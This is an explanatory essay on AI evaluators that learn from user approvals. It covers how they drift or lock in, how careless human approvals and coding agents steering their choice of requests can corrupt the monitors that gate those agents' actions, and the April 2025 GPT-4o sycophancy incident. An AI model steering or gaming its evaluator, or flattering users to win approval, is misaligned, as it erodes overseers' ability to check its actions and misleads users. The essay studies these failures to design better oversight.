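# Drift and lock-in in evaluators that keep learning from deployment feedback

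## What a learning evaluator is and how its verdicts return as training data

A company that runs an AI system at scale cannot have people read every output, so it often uses a second program, called an evaluator, to judge them. An evaluator may grade a chatbot's replies, comment on new code, or decide whether an agent (an AI system that acts through tools such as a command line) may take the step it proposes. Each evaluator applies a standard, which is a written or learned rule for separating acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. Usually the standard stays fixed until an engineer changes it, but a learning evaluator revises its own standard from feedback it receives in use. It treats certain signals as approvals, such as a click on "approve", a thumbs-up or a suggested edit that the user leaves in place. After enough of these, it passes similar outputs more readily.

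A learning evaluator differs from two better-known kinds of evaluator because what users do can change its later verdicts. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to grade outputs. A reward model learns from human preferences to score outputs, and developers then use the scores to train another model. Either can embody a great deal of human judgement, but people gave that judgement beforehand, and users can't affect later verdicts if the prompt and weights don't change. A learning evaluator's verdicts also help decide which outputs people see, and therefore what they can approve or reject next.

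Some evaluators revise themselves with no people involved. The one in *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) reflects on each of its judgements and adds its notes to the prompt for later cases. It has no approvers, the people whose approvals and rejections a learning evaluator learns from, so approvers' habits and oversights cannot make it drift.

### Two systems that learn from approvals

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has a reviewer called Bugbot that comments on pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* announced in April 2026 that Bugbot could now learn from those reviews. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, lists three signals it learns from: a downvote on a Bugbot comment, a reply in which a developer explains what was wrong with the comment, and a human reviewer's comment on a problem that Bugbot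 missed. The system turns these into candidate rules, tests them on incoming pull requests, activates the ones that gather support, and disables active rules that keep drawing complaints. By the time of Zhao's announcement, users had enabled learning on more than 110,000 repositories, which had produced more than 44,000 rules. With fewer than one rule for every two repositories, many probably had none yet. Zhao also reports that developers now resolve nearly 80% of the bugs Bugbot flags before merging, up from 52% in July 2025, but that rise came from offline experiments before the learned rules were introduced, so it isn't evidence that the learning helps.

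*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026), a research prototype, comes closer to an evaluator of agents. It is a coding agent with a separate classifier that determines when the agent must check in with the developer. The classifier is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns weighted features into a probability. Its 13 features include the size of the change, its security sensitivity, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar changes before. The weights start from synthetic examples and change after every decision the developer makes. For example, five approvals on a utility file make a check-in less likely for that file in later sessions, while three denials on an API file make one more likely there.

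To see whether the classifier adapts, Shukla and colleagues fed it 20 invented decisions from either a cautious or a permissive developer, replayed three times. On two small tasks with 11 write operations between them, Hedwig checked in six times after the cautious history and four times after the permissive one. The standard did move with the feedback, but 11 operations and an invented history are far too little evidence to tell how it would move over months with real people.

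### One turn of the loop

The running example is an invented software company whose programmers use a coding agent. Before the agent takes an action with consequences beyond its own working folder, such as deleting a remote branch or uploading a file, it submits a request, which an evaluator allows or refuses. Programmers return about 1,000 verdicts a week on these requests, and the company uses them to update the evaluator every weekend. The weekly updates are also invented, but the evaluator's daily work resembles that of the classifier in Claude Code, the coding agent described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That classifier's prompt is a fixed template with slots for each customer's own rules.

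Notation from *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026), a framework for maintaining LLM judges, helps keep the parts of the loop separate. In it, $p_t$ is the judge's prompt at time $t$, $x_t$ is the case, $\hat{y}_t$ is the judge's score, $f_t$ is the feedback and $H_t$ is the accumulated history. For the company's evaluator, $t$ is measured in weeks and $p_t$ stands for the whole standard, whatever form it takes.

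The judged agent, the system whose outputs the evaluator scores, submits a request $x$. The evaluator applies this week's standard and returns a verdict $\hat{y} = p_t(x)$, here either "allow" or "refuse". An allowed request runs immediately, while a refused one goes back to the agent, usually with a reason.

Very few requests need to reach a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, where a model reviews actions by the coding agent Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent may act freely. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of those denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The ratios depend on the setup,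 but if they held in the example, the company would need about 3.3 million actions a week to collect its 1,000 human verdicts, all of them on requests the evaluator had just refused. To learn anything about the requests the evaluator allows, the company has to deliberately send some of those to people.

The person's response is the feedback $f$. The company stores it in the history $H_t$ together with the request and the original verdict, and at the weekend computes a new standard:

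$$p_{t+1} = U(p_t, H_t)$$

Here $U$ is the update procedure, which might rewrite a prompt, add a rule or adjust a model's weights. Hedwig runs its update after each decision. Some recommender systems update in batches instead. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a model for the shopping app Taobao that trains every two weeks on the previous 14 days of clicks and purchases. An evaluator can also use the history without retraining. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) explores predicting a user's permission decisions by showing a language model the user's earlier decisions, and combines this with the decisions of similar users. When a design pools decisions in this way, one programmer's careless approval can change the verdict a colleague gets.

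Last, the agent adapts to the evaluator's verdicts, and within a session it does so immediately. Anthropic explains that when Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer path, and a person steps in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of its denials, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Over weeks, the agent can change more deeply, because developers may retrain it on which requests succeeded or store past corrections for it to read. Next week's requests therefore depend partly on the standard the evaluator applies this week.

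Let $y$ be the verdict under the company's intended standard, the one its security team would defend after looking at the request properly. The history contains $f$, which the company uses in place of $y$.

### Three ways for the loop to fail

The evaluator learns from the feedback even when it differs from the right verdict. A programmer may approve a request out of habit, in a hurry, or because the last ten were fine. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). At that rate, the 1,000 weekly verdicts would contain 970 approvals and 30 rejections, and an evaluator that allowed everything would agree with its approvers 97% of the time. An evaluator trained on this feedback can drift week by week from the intended standard toward whatever people let through, and it would appear to be improving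 because its success is measured by agreement with those people.

A different failure can occur even when approvers are careful. Suppose an update leads the evaluator to wrongly treat force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a shared branch, as routine. It then allows these requests, no programmer sees them, and no rejection enters $H_t$. Hedwig is somewhat similar, since actions that score above a threshold go through silently and appear only in the summary at the end of the session. Mistaken refusals can also go unnoticed, as when the evaluator blocks a harmless upload and the agent takes another route. This is lock-in, a state in which a mistaken standard persists because the process no longer produces or uses the evidence that would correct it. Bugbot is less exposed to this because a human reviewer can still read code on which it made no comment, and the reviewer's complaint about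 a missed bug feeds back into the rules.

The judged agent can also steer the evaluator through its choice of requests. If some commands or phrasings pass more often than others, an agent that adapts to verdicts will submit more of them. Those requests come to dominate both the history and what approvers see, so the next update fits the evaluator to them. This can happen through trial and error, without any intent by the agent. *EPC* (2026), a protocol for measuring how an evaluator's preferences and an agent's strategy become coupled, notes that the coupling can arise from repeated interaction despite good calibration before deployment. OpenAI also guards against deliberate steering. Trębacz and colleagues monitor for attempts by Codex to game its reviewer, and the system halts a run after repeated denials.

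These failures can easily occur together, but they need different fixes. More attentive approvers bring $f$ closer to $y$ but do nothing about requests that never reach them. Showing people a random sample of the allowed requests recovers some of that missing evidence, though the sample is still limited to requests the agent chose to submit.

### Why freezing the evaluator is not enough

All of this damage to the standard happens through updates, so freezing the evaluator would prevent it. Careless approvals could no longer change the standard, and neither could an agent, though an agent might still learn to get around it. The problem with freezing is that the evaluator's surroundings keep changing.

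The general name for such change is concept drift. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, define it as a change over time in the joint distribution of cases and correct answers, $P_t(x, y) \neq P_{t+1}(x, y)$. This distribution splits into two factors:

$$P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) \times P_t(y \mid x)$$

The first factor describes which cases turn up, and the second describes the right answer to a given case. Either or both can change. If the programmers start using their agent for database migrations, the mix of requests changes while the right answer to each request stays the same. If the company moves customer records into a storage folder that used to hold test files, an upload from that folder that was harmless in March should be refused in April. The text of the request may be the same in both months, so the evaluator may have no way to detect the change. When the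 evaluator's own verdicts cause the change, as when an agent adapts to refusals, researchers call it performative drift, which a separate theory of retraining covers.

A change in the right answers makes a frozen evaluator wrong on cases it used to get right. If only the cases change, which Lu and colleagues note is also called virtual drift, the ideal dividing line between "allow" and "refuse" does not move, and an evaluator that had learned it perfectly would stay accurate. A real evaluator has learned the line only where it had examples, so its verdicts on the new requests may be guesses. Kleinkop and colleagues use the term judge drift for the resulting loss of agreement between a fixed judge and the intended human policy as the stream of cases changes.

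The best measurements of this effect come from Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained judges on answers from older, weaker language models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each test item paired a right and a wrong answer by the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one. On olympiad-style mathematics problems, every judge did worse on the stronger models' answers, across three base models and three training methods. This result alone could just mean that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot.

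A second comparison is more convincing because it tests all the judges on the same strong answers. Judges trained on strong answers beat judges trained on weak ones in every setting, by as much as 7.6 percentage points. When Singh and colleagues gave the older judges further training on the newer, stronger answers, the gap almost closed for two of the three base models. A company that replaces its coding agent with a stronger one every few months should expect similar effects, though perhaps not of the same size, since permission requests differ from mathematics problems.

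Singh and colleagues retrained on correct labels, because a program can check the answers to mathematics problems. In the notation above, they updated on $y$, whereas the company would be updating its evaluator on $f$. Their results support keeping an evaluator current, but they give no reason to suppose that training on approvals will do that.

Freezing the judge may not be possible. Many teams rent their judge through a provider's interface, and the provider can change the model behind it without announcing the change (Li, 2026, *Who Drifted*).

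### When the standard ought to move

People also change their minds about what is acceptable, sometimes because they have learned something. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) lists annotation guidelines and user expectations among the things that change while a judge is deployed. Cursor ran into this while building a classifier that screens its coding agent's actions. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a policy that changed as the team learned. Whenever the categories of behaviour changed, the team had to relabel or rebuild its test cases to avoid testing the current classifier against an outdated view of the problem.

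*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a routine at Meta in which people independently audit the verdicts of judges that assess agents answering customers on behalf of merchants. A disagreement may lead the team to improve the judge, but it may equally lead them to correct a human label or revise a guideline, and the human reference did turn out to need revision.

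A change in the evaluator's standard is therefore not necessarily a failure. The company's evaluator should, for example, start refusing uploads from the folder that now holds customer records. But the log of verdicts would look much the same if the evaluator had grown too strict after a run of hasty rejections. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to work out $y$ for some of those uploads without relying on $f$.

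## Choosing the feedback: what an approval does and does not show

The software company in the running example can choose among several kinds of feedback $f$ to stand in for the intended verdict $y$. Besides explicit approvals, thumbs-ups and edits left in place, it can have a security engineer go through a request properly, or wait to see whether an action it allowed did any damage. Rough values for this company might be:

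| Signal | Delay | Cost | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | Seconds | Interrupts a programmer | Willingness to let the action go ahead |
| Thumbs-up | Seconds or minutes | Almost nothing, but many users never click | Satisfaction with the result at first sight |
| Edit kept | Hours to weeks | Nothing extra | That nobody saw enough reason to change it |
| Expert review | Hours or days | A specialist's time | The intended standard, as well as the expert knows it |
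| Later outcome | Days to months | Tracing the damage to a decision | Whether an allowed action did visible harm |

The signals that take the least effort to give tend to be the furthest from $y$. Keeping an edit takes no effort, so a programmer who checked the code and one who never opened the file leave the same record. A thumbs-up gives a single rating to an output with many qualities. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that selects automatic checks to match people's grades and treats a thumbs-up as meaning that the output met every criterion. Three of the nine practitioners who tried it found it hard to keep all the criteria in mind and wanted to grade one criterion at a time.

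Later outcomes come closest to what the company cares about, but they exist only for requests that someone allowed. Anthropic approximated them for Claude Code by having a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. Harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, and that was on the level of damage to a production system, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in "auto mode", where a classifier reviews the actions. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so they may have been doing different work, but manual approval clearly did not prevent all the serious harm.

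Expert review is the best of the five for most purposes, but it takes a lot of time. At five minutes a request, checking all 1,000 weekly verdicts would take 83 hours, which is two specialists' entire working week. A company is therefore likely to learn mostly from its programmers' approvals and have experts review only a sample.

### What approvers miss

An approval shows that the programmer had the command on the screen and could have stopped it, but not that they read it. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. They could in principle be reading carefully and finding little to object to, since most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command does, so the difference in rates doesn't show how closely they read permission prompts.

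Anthropic also ran a test in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the set-up replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

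Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different testers, and we can't tell from it whether the cause was boredom, haste or growing trust in the agent. People may also be more careful with their own company's systems than in a test environment. But Anthropic says each developer makes dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, which means many real approvals come after the fiftieth prompt.

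This evidence is about approvals, not about an evaluator learning from them. Claude Code's classifier, which uses a fixed template, blocked 89% of the same commands. But the company's evaluator would learn from verdicts like the testers'.

Suppose the company's programmers approve dangerous requests at the same rate as these testers, about 86 in every 100. The history then records those 86 as acceptable, and an evaluator that fitted the verdicts perfectly would learn to approve them too. An ordinary classifier could do worse. If it can't distinguish the 14 refused requests from the others, it can learn only that people approve such requests with probability 0.86. If it allows any request with an approval probability above one half, it will allow all 100. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.86 more precise.

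Majority votes don't help either. If three programmers judged each request independently and each caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, a majority vote would catch only about 5%. Refusing a request whenever at least one programmer objected would catch about 36%, but would also block more harmless requests.

Claude Code's classifier would look like a poor evaluator if it were judged by its agreement with the testers. It agreed with them on only 247 of the 1,053 commands (23%), because it blocked 800 that they approved and allowed six that they blocked. An evaluator that allowed everything would have agreed with the testers on 910 commands (86%) but missed every dangerous one.

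A short calculation shows how little a single approval may be worth. Suppose that 1% of the requests reaching the company's programmers are dangerous, and that the programmers catch these at the testers' rate. Among 1,000 verdicts there are then ten dangerous requests, of which the programmers approve about 8.6. With 970 approvals in total,

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{8.6}{970} \approx 0.9\%$$

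The approval lowers the risk from 1% to 0.9%, while a rejection raises it to about 4.5%. A rejection is therefore far more informative, though most rejections would still concern something other than danger. The 1% starting risk is invented, but an approval can't reduce the risk by much as long as approvers miss most of what is dangerous.

Some approvals cover requests that nobody has seen yet. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. If the company logged each command run under such a rule as an approval, one decision could produce hundreds of training examples.

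### Standards that move

Better attention would not make the feedback constant, because careful people also change what they accept. The largest measurement of this comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions did not change. They estimated

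$$\text{BothBad}_{ipt} = \alpha_p + \beta \cdot \text{Months}_t + \varepsilon_{ipt}$$

where $i$ is a vote, $p$ a pair of models and $t$ the time. The term $\alpha_p$ absorbs how good the two models are, so $\beta$ captures only how verdicts on the same pair change. It came out at 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average "both are bad" share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes both in mid-to-late 2023 and in 2024, and the share rose in every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

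The rise does not seem to come mainly from harder prompts or changes to the website. The trend hardly moved when Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, and on easy English prompts it was still 1.30 points a month. While the voting page stayed the same, it was 1.03 points a month. The voters themselves seem to have become harsher. Among voters seen over at least a month, as identified by network address, the same voter's share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers who arrived later also started out harsher, which suggests that they had formed their expectations elsewhere.

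In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points on unchanged pairs. Comparisons therefore seem more stable over time than approvals, but the better of two suggestions may still be unacceptable. A company that collects feedback on code suggestions, for example, could ask for both comparisons and approvals. Comparisons hardly apply to permission requests, because the programmer has one command to allow or refuse.

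The overall rejection rate showed almost none of this. Across the whole site, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over the same period, the models improved so much that an average model from the end would be expected to score 78% against an average model from the start. Rising standards had roughly cancelled out the rise in quality. A team watching only its approval rate could miss a large shift in standards, though verdicts on frozen reference cases would reveal it.

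Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters wanted better answers or had become better at spotting flaws in them. If the voters had learned to notice errors, their later labels are closer to $y$ and a learning evaluator should follow them. If they had only grown used to better models, whether the evaluator should follow the later labels depends on what the company wants it to measure. Arena's voters are volunteers who enjoy comparing chatbots, so programmers at work may not change at the same speed.

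Standards can also shift because bad cases become rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some participants that share then fell to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. This experiment had only 21 participants, but larger experiments found the same effect. It persisted when people were warned that blue dots would become rarer, and when they were told to stay consistent and offered a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.

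The same thing happened when Levari and colleagues asked participants to act as ethics reviewers for 240 research proposals. Once unethical proposals had become rare, the participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. If a successful evaluator leads the coding agent to stop asking to do dangerous things, the programmers may start to refuse harmless requests, and the evaluator would then learn to be stricter than anyone intended.

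But rarity can also make people more lenient. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. The 51 people in the analysis widened their idea of blue when they got no feedback. When they learned after each dot whether they had been right, they narrowed it and missed more of the dots that counted as blue. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice themselves answering "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback find that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious about saying "blue".

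Older research on long watch-keeping tasks, which Lyu and colleagues review, also found more misses when targets were rare. Anthropic's testers fit that pattern, missing more planted commands as ordinary prompts accumulated. The prompts interrupted their other work, which may be why they behaved differently from the people watching dots. The company can't safely guess which pattern its programmers will follow, but it could find out by planting a few requests with known answers among the real ones, as Anthropic did, and tracking how many its programmers catch.

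A person's standard may not be fully formed when grading starts. Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use EvalGen on 100 outputs from a program that extracts entity names from tweets. Two began by requiring every extracted entity to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the outputs broke this rule, both wanted to relax it to most entities. Others saw kinds of bad output they hadn't imagined and wanted to add criteria. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

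Relaxing a criterion to suit the outputs could sensibly correct a rule that was too strict, or it could mean the judged agent's habits are becoming the standard. One participant twice marked down an output that seemed fine to stay consistent with earlier grades, so consistent grades don't prove that the standard is settled. With nine participants in sessions of about an hour, the study can't show how common any of this is, but it does give a reason to trust an approver's first few dozen verdicts less than later ones and to let people revise those early verdicts. An evaluator that learns after every verdict would learn from the early ones before the approver had worked out what to look for.

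### How an evaluator changes its approvers

So far the approvers' standards have moved for reasons outside the evaluator. Its own verdicts can also move them, and then the feedback is no longer an independent check. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this in three steps:

1. Fifty people looked at arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.
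2. A neural network trained on those 5,000 judgements chose "more sad" for 65% of new arrays.
3. Fifty new people did the same task, giving their own answer to each array before seeing the network's. They had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time beforehand. With the network they averaged 56.3%, and in the last block of trials they reached 61.4%.

The second step is the same arithmetic that turned 86 passed requests into 100. People disagreed a lot about the faces, and when labels are noisy, a network can raise its accuracy by favouring the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this with artificial labels. A network trained on accurate labels with a 3-point tilt towards "more sad" reproduced the 3 points, while one trained on random labels with the same tilt answered "more sad" every time. Besides containing mistakes, careless approvals therefore make the evaluator exaggerate whatever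 tilt remains.

The third step suggests that hiding the evaluator's verdict until the approver has answered doesn't prevent influence. Participants answered before seeing the network's response to each array, but their answers still shifted because they had learned from its responses to earlier arrays. A company that wants uninfluenced verdicts would need some approvers who never see the evaluator's decisions.

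There was no such shift when participants saw other people's answers instead of the network's. Participants who believed that the network was a person picked up less of its bias, but still some. In a separate task with moving dots, people shown a biased algorithm became more biased, while the average error of people shown an accurate one fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. The two algorithms had equally large effects, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more, so asking approvers whether the evaluator has swayed them is unlikely to reveal much.

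Influence on approvers is not bad in itself, and a good evaluator could train its approvers to judge better. The experiments also omit part of the loop, because Glickman and Sharot never retrained the network on the third group's answers. They don't know how long the learned bias lasts. Their participants made quick perceptual judgements, whereas a programmer can reread a command before approving it.

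Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, work out in theory what happens when the loop keeps turning. In their model, one AI system and $N-1$ people all try to estimate the same unknown number. At each step everyone makes a fresh, noisy measurement. The AI system also absorbs the people's beliefs, giving their confidence a weight $\lambda_1$, and the people absorb the AI system's belief with a weight $\lambda_2$. If $p$ is the confidence a participant has earned from its own measurements and $q$ its total confidence, then

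$$q^{\text{AI}}_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_1 \sum_{i} q^{i}_{t} \qquad\text{and}\qquad q^{i}_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_2\, q^{\text{AI}}_{t}$$

People mistakenly treat the AI system's belief as independent evidence when it partly consists of their own beliefs fed back to them. Each round trip multiplies this recycled confidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. When the product is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while confidence from real measurements grows only by a fixed amount per step, so early errors outweigh everything learned later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group almost surely fails to converge on the truth in this case, and almost surely converges on it when the product is at most 1.

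The threshold can be surprisingly low. A group of 100 programmers and one evaluator crosses it if both weights exceed 0.1, meaning each side discounts the other's confidence by a factor of less than ten. Qiu and colleagues add that people usually trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so a large group doesn't necessarily cross the threshold. The company can also lower the product, for instance by giving less weight to verdicts from people who have been watching the evaluator's decisions.

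This is a form of lock-in in which correcting evidence keeps arriving but no longer has any effect. Whether real groups behave like this is much less certain. Qiu and colleagues ran simulations in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum. The same model played an authority that summarised their beliefs and broadcast the summary. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the instructions specified how far the simulated people should trust the authority, and no new evidence about the topics was introduced, so some convergence was to be expected.

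Qiu and colleagues also looked at WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations from a site offering access to ChatGPT, and measured how varied the users' messages on moral, political and religious subjects were. The results were mixed. Over time, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three model updates they could test. When they followed the most active users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They say they don't know why the drops occurred and that other causes remain possible. Less variety is not the same as error, so this is at most an early sign of the lock-in in their model, and none of the evidence involves approvals of an agent's actions.

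### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of approvals shifting a standard in a real product involves ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025) quotes chief executive Sam Altman's admission that it had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

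OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals and their weights together act as the standard for a good response. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The clicks probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

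A thumbs-up shows that the user liked the response, but not that the response was good for them. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises work by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, which found that sycophantic responses made people trust and prefer the AI more, but also made them less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with another person. Training on thumbs-ups for such responses rewards the model for an effect that its users would have reason to regret, and a capable model might even learn to manipulate users into approving.

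OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good, but they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, and the release process included no test for it. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to see how it compared, and those users seemed to like it. The measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between responses and patterns of use. At least one of these was the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the training, so a model trained to earn more approval should be expected to score well on it.

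The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead of these impressions. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

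This was a single training run that engineers planned and released, so it lacked the continuous updating of a learning evaluator. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and blames the combination of changes, so we don't know how far the thumbs signal alone would have moved the model. The case closely resembles the company's weekend update. In both, an approval signal was added to the standard, a more reliable signal lost influence, and the result scored well on a test based on approvals. There was no lock-in, because OpenAI had kept the old version and received complaints from outside the signals it was training on.

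In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That change would help with flattery that users tire of, but less with flattery they keep enjoying, because satisfaction still measures what people like.

The changes to the release process go further. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional trial phase for users willing to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is only expert impressions and A/B tests look good. Under that rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update if someone had been willing to hold back a popular model because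 it felt slightly off to testers.

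## Storing and weighting past approvals

OpenAI could undo its April update by restoring the previous model because a single release had caused the damage. A learning evaluator takes in new approvals every week, so undoing one mistake requires tracing its effects. How hard that is depends on how the evaluator stores past feedback.

The software company has four main options. It can keep a running score for each kind of request, such as force-pushes, and allow the kinds that score above a threshold. It can have a language model revise the evaluator's prompt or rubric (a written list of criteria) in response to the feedback. It can save past requests with their verdicts and show the evaluator the ones most similar to each new request. Or it can train the evaluator's weights on the feedback.

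| What the evaluator carries | How a mistaken approval enters | How to take it out |
|---|---|---|
| A score for each kind of request | It shifts the score by a small, known amount | Recompute the score without it |
| A prompt or rubric | A model may turn it into a rule that covers many requests | Delete the rule and anything derived from it |
| A memory of past cases | It becomes an example for similar requests | Correct the stored verdict |
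| Trained weights | It changes many weights at once, by amounts nobody can read off | Retrain from an earlier version on a corrected history |

Some systems combine these. Hedwig, for example, uses both approval counts and trained weights.

### Two ways to average

Let $a_t$ be 1 if a programmer approves the $t$-th request of some kind and 0 if the programmer rejects it, and let $m_t$ be the score after that verdict. A running average gives every verdict the same weight:

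$$m_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} a_i = m_{t-1} + \frac{a_t - m_{t-1}}{t}$$

The second form shows why the score changes more slowly as verdicts accumulate. The $t$-th verdict moves the score $1/t$ of the way toward that verdict, so the thousandth verdict can change the score by at most a thousandth.

An exponentially weighted average uses a fixed step $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 instead:

$$m_t = (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1} + \alpha a_t$$

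Substituting the rule into itself over and over gives

$$m_t = (1-\alpha)^t m_0 + \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}(1-\alpha)^{t-i}a_i$$

A verdict enters with weight $\alpha$, and after $k$ more verdicts its weight is $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the weight halves every 69 verdicts. Forgetting old verdicts makes the score noisier, so it is never more precise than a plain average of about 200 verdicts, however long the history gets.

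Suppose programmers should reject every force-push, but they carelessly approve the first 100 and correctly reject the rest. The right score is 0, so the score equals the error. After $k$ rejections, the running average is $100/(100+k)$, which reaches 10% after 900 rejections. The weighted average, if it starts at 0, rises to $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ during the careless period. It then falls as $0.63 \times 0.99^k$ and reaches 10% after about 184 rejections.

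When 100 careless approvals follow 10,000 sound rejections, they raise the running average by only 1 percentage point but the weighted average by 63, the same as with no history. If the evaluator allows force-pushes whenever the score exceeds one half, 69 careless approvals are enough to allow them under the weighted average, compared with about 10,000 under the running average.

So the running average retains early mistakes, while the weighted average drifts with recent ones. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces this drift but slows the correction of mistakes. At $\alpha = 0.001$, the 100 careless approvals move the score by just under 10%, but a score of 1 that should be 0 needs about 2,300 correct verdicts to fall to 0.1, compared with 230 at $\alpha = 0.01$.

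These rates apply per verdict rather than per day. If the company kept one score for all 1,000 weekly verdicts with $\alpha = 0.01$, the score at the end of each week would contain almost nothing from the week before. With the same setting, an old verdict on a kind of request that gets ten verdicts a week would take seven weeks to lose half its weight. The company therefore needs to choose $\alpha$ separately for common and rare requests, or let weights decline by date. It could also use a larger step for an expert's verdict than for a hurried click. But under either rule, a kind of request that no longer reaches anyone keeps its old score because no new verdicts arrive.

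Neither rule can distinguish an afternoon of careless decisions from a real change in circumstances. Once customer records have moved into the upload folder, the latest 100 refusals are right and the 10,000 earlier approvals are out of date, so the weighted rule does better. Giving older decisions less weight also doesn't correct mistakes that approvers make at a steady rate, so with approvers like Anthropic's testers, both averages for dangerous requests would settle near 0.86.

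A company can easily remove a mistaken verdict from a score if it has kept a log. For a running average, it subtracts the verdict from the total and divides by the number of verdicts left. In a weighted average, the verdict's position also matters, so the simplest method is to recompute the score from the log without that verdict. These methods work for any evaluator that keeps such a score. Prompts, memories and model weights have no comparable formula, so evidence about them has to come from experiments.

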